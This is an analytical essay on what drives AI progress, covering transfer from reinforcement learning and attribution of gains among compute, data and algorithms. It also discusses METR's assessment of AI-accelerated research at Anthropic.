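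Training on a new subject can also lower a model's performance on one it learned earlier. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38 to 25 percent. In the opposite order, the science score reached 41 percent. A model trained on a mix of mathematics, science and logic from the start scored 40 percent in science and 95 percent in logic, compared with 27 and 64 percent for the worst order. Breadth therefore depends on the order and mix of subjects in training as well as on the number of iterations.

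Working habits seem to transfer best. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a strong open model, on 1,700 programming tasks and tested it on six outside benchmarks. Before this training, the model's median failed attempt on one of these benchmarks passed 86 percent of the required tests. In its failed attempts, the model had usually lost track of a requirement, tested too little, broken something that worked or relied on a poor check of its own. The paper concludes that the model already had most of the knowledge and that RL taught it "a way of finishing work".

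In two smaller studies, training on mathematics also helped models with some programming tasks. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models trained to use a teacher's feedback on mathematics also made better use of feedback on programming, although their first answers were no better than before. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to pick the best of several answers. This skill transferred from mathematics to programming, but little in the other direction.

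Amodei also told Patel that he already sees substantial transfer from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. His remaining doubt about long-term progress is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction and found that RL on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. But if the gain hardly depends on the training material, it must come largely from what the model already knew.

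So far the evidence supports about half of Amodei's prediction. RL on a few subjects improves performance in others, mainly those that pretraining already covered well. In unfamiliar subjects, each new skill still seems to need its own practice, as Patel suspected. Nearly all of these experiments used small models and a few thousand problems. The largest developers train on far more, so transfer may well be broader at their scale.

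### Does breadth pay for itself?

So far breadth has been a result of training. The argument that it is also a cause has three premises:

1. A company can sell a general model for more uses than a narrow one, so it earns more.
2. The revenue pays for more compute, which makes the next model better.
3. Learning one task makes others easier to learn, so a broad model gets more out of the same training.

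The first two premises describe a loop through the market and need each other. The third is about learning and could be true even if nobody sold anything. (A general system might also speed up AI research, which would be another loop.)

The first premise is plausible, because one expensive training run can serve lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren. Specialised models aren't usually a cheaper alternative. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best systems in most fields today are general, and that developers typically make a specialised model by training a general one further. But sales can also grow through strength in a single field. The product Amodei discusses most in the interview is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its customers range from banks to drug companies, but they don't necessarily use it for a wide range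 of tasks.

Anthropic's accounts are a useful test of the second premise. Amodei puts its revenue at $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, or roughly tenfold growth each year. Epoch AI estimates that its compute spending grew only about fourfold a year. By those estimates, the company spent more than four times its revenue on compute in 2023, and investors must have covered the difference. Because revenue has since grown much faster than compute spending, customers could pay for a rising share of that spending.

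They could not have paid for everything at the 2025 level of sales. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending about four times as much per quarter on compute as it had earned per quarter in 2025, so either sales had to keep growing very fast or investors had to keep paying. Much of the industry's compute also comes from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which can draw on profits from shopping, advertising and older software. AI revenue is becoming an important source of funding for compute, but for most of the period since 2023, companies and investors paid for it in the expectation of later revenue. Breadth may have helped attract this money too, since investors will presumably pay more for a technology that might do any kind of office work than for one that only writes programs, though this effect is hard to measure.

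The clearest demonstration of the third premise uses an artificial task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks to decide whether 16 particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. This is difficult to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance. None of the 40 networks trained only on this task learned it, even after two billion examples, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included four easier tasks, each on four of the same bits. The first layer probably learns the four easy answers and the next layer combines them.

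Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to read the internet. AlphaZero and AlphaFold became excellent with almost no breadth. The RL studies show that training a language model on one subject can improve its performance on others, but not consistently, and sometimes makes it worse. The third premise is therefore true of some tasks, probably those that build on others, but not as a general rule.

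### Cause or outcome

On the opposing view, generality is a side effect of training and doesn't cause anything itself. Broad data and large amounts of compute produce a model that is both general and strong, and people pay for the strength. Amodei's own account of GPT-2 fits this view, since the training text was what changed. Even the experiment with 16 bits fits it, because the easy tasks helped by being in the data during training, and a developer could remove those abilities from the finished network and keep the hard one.

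Michaud and colleagues cut parts out of trained networks to keep one skill and remove others. They tentatively found that this produced better small, specialised models than training them from scratch. If that holds for large models, breadth may be necessary to learn a narrow skill but not to retain it.

An experiment to test whether breadth contributes to further gains or is only a by-product of the data would have to vary breadth while holding data and compute fixed. A developer could train one general model, make a copy and remove most of the copy's abilities outside mathematics. Both models would have the same training history and, ideally, the same score in mathematics. The developer would then train both, with equal compute, on a subject new to both. The general model would learn faster than the copy if its breadth helped, and at the same rate if it did not.

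Removing the skills is the difficult part of the experiment. Michaud and colleagues found that skills often share the same parts of a network, so cutting out one damages another, and in other cases a supposedly removed skill came back after a little training. The experiment would need a third model with equally large but random cuts, to show how much of any slowdown came from the cutting itself.

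A laboratory can't run this experiment on the market, so the closest substitute would be to break revenue down by use. If programming alone had brought in enough to pay for Anthropic's compute, the company could have financed the same growth with a much narrower model.

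## Methods for dividing the credit among the factors

Dividing the credit for AI progress is hard because compute, methods and data have all improved over the same years, and the effect of each depends on the others. Researchers convert the factors into a common unit and then estimate how much each contributed, either from statistics on existing models or by retraining old designs.

### A common unit

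Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, due to better algorithms or data. If reaching a certain score took 9 × 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10^24 this year, software progress was threefold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

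Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. A developer with software that is three times as efficient and ten times the compute has 30 times the effective compute. Its model should do as well as one trained with the old software and 30 times the old compute. The shares are again proportional to the logarithms of the gains. Since ln 10 is 2.30 and ln 3 is 1.10, compute gets 68 percent of the credit and software 32 percent.

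The unit can overstate software progress when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. Counting this as thirtyfold software progress leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to come first. Distillation reproduced most of BERT's abilities with less compute but did not produce new ones.

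### Why the order matters

The calculation above assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that compute rises tenfold and a new method is worth 2× at the old scale but 5× at the new one. The table shows effective compute, measured by how much compute the old method would need for the same result:

| | Old compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
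| Old method | 1 | 10 |
| New method | 2 | 50 |

Effective compute rises from 1 to 50, but the split of credit between compute and the method depends on which changes first. If compute grows first, it contributes a factor of 10 and the method contributes a factor of 5. If the method changes first, it contributes a factor of 2 and compute contributes a factor of 25.

| Order | Factor from compute | Factor from method | Compute's share |
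|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 10 | 5 | 59% |
| Method first | 25 | 2 | 82% |
| Shapley average | 15.8 | 3.2 | 71% |

The last row uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a profit that several people earned together. It averages each factor's logarithmic contribution over every possible order of the factors. Two factors have two orders, three have six and five have 120.

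If the method had been worth 2× at both scales, effective compute would have risen only 20-fold. The extra factor of 2.5 arises because both the method and the scale changed. Shapley averaging credits half of this factor, on a logarithmic scale, to each. This is a fair convention, but nothing in the data supports an equal split over any other.

It also doesn't show what would have happened without one of the changes, which is often what people want to know. Effective compute would be 2 instead of 50 without the extra compute, a loss of 82 percent of the logarithmic gain, and 10 without the new method, a loss of 41 percent. Both figures are correct even though they add up to 123 percent.

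### Statistics on existing models

Researchers can estimate software progress by fitting a formula to existing models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They took the Chinchilla formula and let its penalties for limited model size and limited data shrink by a fixed percentage each year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall roughly 20,000-fold over a decade.

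The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose the size of a run after seeing how good their methods are. A company with excellent methods might stop at a modest amount of data because that is enough to beat its rivals. Small runs would then perform unusually well for their size, so the regression would credit too little of the improvement to data and too much to better methods over time. If the companies with the best methods also used the most data, the regression would instead credit too much to data.

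In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year came out as 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second. Some evidence supports the first case, since experiments that hold the method fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data, while the 2024 regression gave about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill estimates that the regression overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine.

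Taken literally, this objection would reduce estimated progress from threefold a year to 13 percent a year, or about threefold over the decade. That is probably too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a nearly eightfold gain even in very small experiments. Whitfill also warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The objection shows that the regression can be badly wrong, but it doesn't give a reliable correction.

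Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale became the ECI, avoided part of this problem in 2025. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share a training recipe, so their differences should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models over time, b rose by 0.297 a year, and a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, the compute to gain as much without better software.

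The best models improved by a total of 0.55 units a year, so software accounted for a little more than half. The other 0.25 units would require compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest language models. This agreement is reassuring, but the division is very uncertain. The first two Llama families imply software progress of 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Across the full range of estimates, software adds 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine tenths of the total. The method also assumes that k is constant, which excludes techniques that help more at larger scale.

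A simpler approach is to pick a score and track the smallest training run that reaches it, but the results can be absurd when they depend on a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244-million-fold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, found in a review that published error ranges ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess is tenfold a year, including gains from training after pretraining, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold.

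Prices suggest a lower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score with open-weight models by a factor of 3.2 a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. But this figure measures the cost of using a model, which can fall without a change in the cost of training one.

### What separates good models from weaker ones

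Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used regression for a different purpose. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They calculated compute with the 6 × N × D rule and fitted

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

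With these numbers, ten times the compute raises a score from 50 to 69 percent. The period term represents progress that all developers share, the developer term represents a company's own techniques, and the remainder represents what is specific to one model.

Mertens and colleagues then used Shapley averaging to divide up the variation in scores. Compute accounted for 32 percent of it across all models and 45 percent among those from major developers. Shared progress accounted for only 3 to 10 percent, depending on the sample. In the same regression, though, shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. It explains little of the variation because the models all came out within two and a half years, while a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

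Mertens and colleagues used another calculation to find that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. For the best model in a period, they added up the terms of the regression and worked out compute's share of the total, which was 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. This share depends on the starting point used, so the growth between periods is easier to interpret. Compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold and shared progress rose 7.5-fold, which gives compute 81 percent of the growth, ignoring the other two terms.

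The figure of 5,000 is hard to believe if it refers to those two models. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and an overestimate would make the model look inefficient, which is how it looks in this regression. The main conclusion would hold even if compute had risen only 500-fold, because its share would still be 76 percent.

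Software matters much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. Microsoft's models appear about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek's. Part of Microsoft's advantage probably comes from distillation, because its small Phi models were trained on large amounts of synthetic text, and the regression doesn't count the compute behind the models that generated it.

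### Retraining old designs

An experiment avoids Whitfill's problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with up to 29 million parameters, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

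The advantage of the transformer over the LSTM grew with scale. It was 7.9× at a fairly high loss and 29× at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the scale of 2023, and added estimates for other changes:

| Change | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of parameters and tokens | 3.7× | 16% |
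| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two innovations therefore account for 88 percent of the gain, and both help more at larger scale. The remaining 2.6× comes to only about 9 percent a year. If this is right, most measured software progress came from using those two innovations with increasing amounts of compute.

The order of changes matters here as well. The compute of notable models grew about ten-million-fold over the period. As a rough calculation, suppose the new methods together were worth 16× at the starting scale (7.9× from the experiments and 2× from other designs). Compute's share of the growth in effective compute is then about two thirds if compute changes first and nearly nine tenths if the methods change first. Shapley averaging gives 78 percent.

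The main weakness is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend over five powers of ten, and small errors in their slopes can change the total greatly. An apparently earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930×. The two innovations still account for most of the gain when the difference in slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller. But nobody knows how well a carefully tuned LSTM would do at large scale, and the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or experiments with different training text.

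Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the model recipe and the training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for an open model and a public collection of training text, then trained combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, compared with 3.7 times for the same switch in model recipe.

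Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from models, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as models, or 66 percent of the total. The order in which the two are credited hardly matters here, because better data helped about equally whichever model recipe they used. Adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores.

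The 2019 training collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, similar to those used to train GPT-2. By 2025, collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained filter to select text that improves performance. If such filters favour text that resembles exam questions, some of the performance gain may not carry over to other tasks.

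The result may also not hold at larger scale. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little room for useless material, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection than from repeating a carefully filtered one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* mentions a study that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Small experiments may instead understate the value of better model designs, because many of these designs keep very large runs from failing, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure that benefit.

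### Four answers to different questions

The four studies compared different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about whether compute, a few old inventions or better data deserves most of the credit.

| Study | What it compares | Scale | Where better data counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | The best models over time | Up to the frontier | Software progress |
| Mertens and colleagues | Models released in 2022–2025 | Small models to the frontier | Shared progress, developer or remainder |
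| Gundlach and colleagues | Designs from 2012–2023 | Tiny runs, extended to 10^22 FLOP | Outside the main total |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text from 2019–2025 | Up to 10^19 FLOP | Data |

Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Their 3.7× estimate covers later changes to the model, whose effect Gundlach and colleagues also found to be small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates a gain of perhaps tenfold from improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer, but it relies heavily on the same experiments.

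Patel and Han also compare data and models at equal compute, so their result is consistent with compute driving most progress overall, even if data drives most software progress. If their gains of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from models held at every scale, and compute grew fivefold a year for six years, compute would get 72 percent of the credit, data 18 percent and models 10 percent.

The gains in Patel and Han's experiment multiply to about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year, far below the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues report. Larger scale, distillation and later training could explain the difference, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The value of data is also disputed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the comparison's own new collection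 was supposedly worth 10×.

The evidence that better data drives software progress at the frontier is mostly indirect. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks are not very different. Epoch AI considers two explanations plausible, better data and methods that work better at scale. For data, it cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the move from raw web pages to heavily processed and synthetic text, and to companies' large spending on data. It also notes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than methods that need scale.

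### Do methods that need scale count as software progress?

Forethought uses an extrapolation from the study by Gundlach and colleagues to show how much the estimated efficiency gain depends on compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold (doubling every 7 months) if one follows the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold (doubling every 13 months) with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

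Forethought suspects that even this understates the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, as a constant 2×. Two other studies find that the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ. One puts it at 7× for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× for 10^20 FLOP.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on the reference model. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer keeps using the same mixture-of-experts design with ever more compute. The design's efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer.

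This matters for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, they would improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. Many forecasts depend on

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

and predict an explosion if r is high enough, usually above 1. If growing compute inflated past efficiency gains, these forecasts used too high a value of r. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, according to a review by researchers at the University of Chicago. Some of the credit for better methods may therefore belong to R&D compute.

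Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection in principle but thinks it hardly affects the figures AI companies calculate for themselves. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it measures a gain of 3.3×. To remove the effect of growing compute, it would use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5×.

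These two calculations correspond to the two orders in the earlier example: the company's usual method changes compute first, and the corrected one changes the method first. Compute's share of the tenfold total is 48 percent in one case and 60 percent in the other. This gap is smaller than the one between 59 and 82 percent above because compute grew only threefold. If the company measured every few months, the two answers would be even closer. The growing advantage of an old invention such as the transformer would not appear in the comparison, because the old and new recipes both include it.

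Davidson's argument is sound, but it has limits. He is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. In his example, the correction lowers the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter, enough to bring an r of 1.2 below 1. His argument also doesn't justify public estimates that span a decade and include the switch to the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues use the public estimate of threefold a year in their calculation, which they acknowledge would change if the benefit of algorithms depends on scale.

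Progress that depends on scale can still be fast at constant compute. Forethought points out that larger runs may make new methods worth finding. Researchers with today's computers could therefore have better options than researchers had in 2017, even if compute stopped growing. Past growth rates are a poor guide to how many such methods remain.

### Where iterations and breadth go

None of the four studies gives training iterations their own share of the credit. Compute already includes them, and a separate share would be rather arbitrary because it depends on the batch size. With the Chinchilla balance between model size and data, ten times the compute means 3.2 times the tokens. If the batch size stays the same, the number of iterations also rises 3.2-fold and accounts for half of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. If the batch size grows 3.2-fold instead, the number of iterations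 doesn't change and its share is zero. Below the critical batch size, both runs would end with about the same loss.

Studies often count gains from reinforcement learning iterations under another category. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and pretraining tokens, so their method attributes any benefit from later training to the developer or to the remainder. Epoch AI counts the early reasoning models as a roughly tenfold gain in software efficiency, although developers also paid for the extra training steps and users paid for the longer answers.

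Breadth is mostly combined into a single score rather than measured separately. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, Patel and Han average ten benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues combine 38. The effect of breadth can also be counted as an effect of data. When Patel and Han replace pages linked from Reddit with text from the whole web, the 12.0× includes any benefit from the wider range of subjects.

If breadth causes later gains, these methods credit those gains to other factors. An improvement counts as compute when revenue from a general model pays for a larger training run, and as software progress when the model helps researchers find a better method. The shares would be the same whether that revenue had paid for all of the run or none of it.

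## Which factor drives gains now

The main driver of AI progress could mean the factor that contributes most of the gain, the one that explains a change in pace, or the one whose loss would slow progress most. These can be different factors. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points in one year, 7 from more training compute and 3 from better software, and by 16 points the next, 7 from compute and 9 from software. Compute contributes 14 of the 26 points, but the whole speed-up comes from software. If researchers need chips to find better software, then without compute growth in the second year the company would lose all 7 points from compute and some of the 9 from software.

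### Where most of the gain comes from

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. The compute used to train the largest language models appears to have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though data on closed models are sparse.

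Compute accounts for around half of the yearly gain of 14 points, according to a rough estimate based on the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues. On the study's scale, a fivefold increase in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 0.69 to 0.83 units apart on that scale, depending on the version of Sonnet, and are 20 points apart on the current index. An increase of 0.27 units therefore corresponds to about 6.5 to 8 points.

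This conversion is crude, and the number behind it is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues' own estimates of software's share ranged from a fifth to nine tenths of the total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. Mertens and colleagues' frontier regression attributes about 80 percent to compute, though for models released before April 2025. If compute's share is roughly half, it is probably still the largest single factor, because better data, better methods and later training share the other half.

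The compute used in a single training run can be a poor guide to what drives gains. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop. On that comparison alone, training compute explains none of GPT-5's improvement. But the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and most of the company's development compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 presumably benefited from that research despite its smaller final training run. Outsiders have had little data on closed models since then, so it is hard to tell whether the flagship models of 2026 returned to the earlier trend of rising training compute.

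Reasoning probably accounts for only part of the other 8 points, the gap between 14 and 6. Once reasoning models did better, developers had less reason to put their best work into other models, and that alone would have made those models fall behind.

Training iterations have no separate share here because they already count as compute, though reinforcement learning (RL) steps probably account for much of the gap between reasoning models and other models. Generality has no share either, because a broad index already measures breadth, so using breadth to explain a rise in the index would be circular.

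### Why the pace changed in 2024

Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020, which gives no reason to think that faster compute growth explains the change of pace in 2024.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, looked at the laboratories separately in a comment from November 2026. The slope of the best ECI score roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and was nearly constant before and after. OpenAI's models account for the change, because they overtook the others and set the record for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. AI help with research can't have been the main cause, since the coding agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

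The most likely cause of current gains is training models to reason with reinforcement learning (RL). This is the best evidence that training iterations, at least trial-and-error ones, can change the pace of progress. But OpenAI's models also wrote longer answers and used far more RL compute, and nobody has separated the effects of these changes from the effect of the extra RL steps.

In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has since published figures showing how the perplexity of its pretraining has improved over time, and has called on other developers to do the same. Such figures could help outsiders separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the illustrative run's loss of 1.93 corresponds to a perplexity of 6.9. If a company's perplexity kept improving at the old pace while its benchmark scores began rising faster,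 the extra gain would most likely have come from later training or longer answers.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's models began improving faster about a year after OpenAI's did, and the proposed cause is different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

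METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates their effort as equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Its summary, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, pretraining and RL efficiency over time, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

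The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see and METR finds hard to interpret.

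Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of the 2018 batch-size study, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell by how much, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

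### How firm the factor of 1.9 is

METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new rate as 29 points a year, so the old rate was about 15. These are points on Anthropic's index, which may not match Epoch's.

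The interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes METR's way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

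The result also depends on models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models.

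dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's argument against a jump alone doesn't exclude a jump combined with a steeper slope. A company can produce a jump once by releasing a larger model, while a steeper slope adds to the gain every year. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the chart contains fewer independent observations than points.

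METR lists reasons its estimate of the speed-up may be too high or too low in its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. The staff on the project disagreed, though most came to accept a figure of about two.

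It is fairly safe to conclude that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, because even the lowest of these estimates is above 1. Whether they improved slightly faster or twice as fast depends on the analysis.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Training compute grew no faster than before, but it was still growing and improving the models, so it may account for a large part of the total gain.

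METR also considered a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough as causes of the speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, any of these may have started it, but none can explain why it has lasted so long. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

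The 80 percent applies to the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, or 38 percent of the current pace. Without AI assistance, Anthropic's models would still be improving at 1.18 times their old rate. So even if METR is right, 80 percent is about twice AI's share of total progress at Anthropic.

Some of the published evidence comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Those with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

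Code output gives a lower figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, put this into several standard economic models in which coding is only one part of a researcher's job. If lines of code are as good and as concise as before, all the models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the assumption is questionable because AI can easily write more lines than a task needs. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a LessWrong post, contains a lower guess of about 1.55 times, in which its author has little confidence.

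Gains like these may not be large enough to explain a 1.9-fold rise in the rate of progress. Suppose training compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as the rough estimate for the whole industry suggests. That half has not sped up, so software's contribution must have risen 2.8-fold, from 0.5 to 1.4 times the earlier total rate. METR thought beforehand that a clear speed-up would be surprising, because progress depends on growing compute and research has diminishing returns. Some other input to research must therefore have grown a great deal.

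### Chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli thinks that part of the missing input is R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

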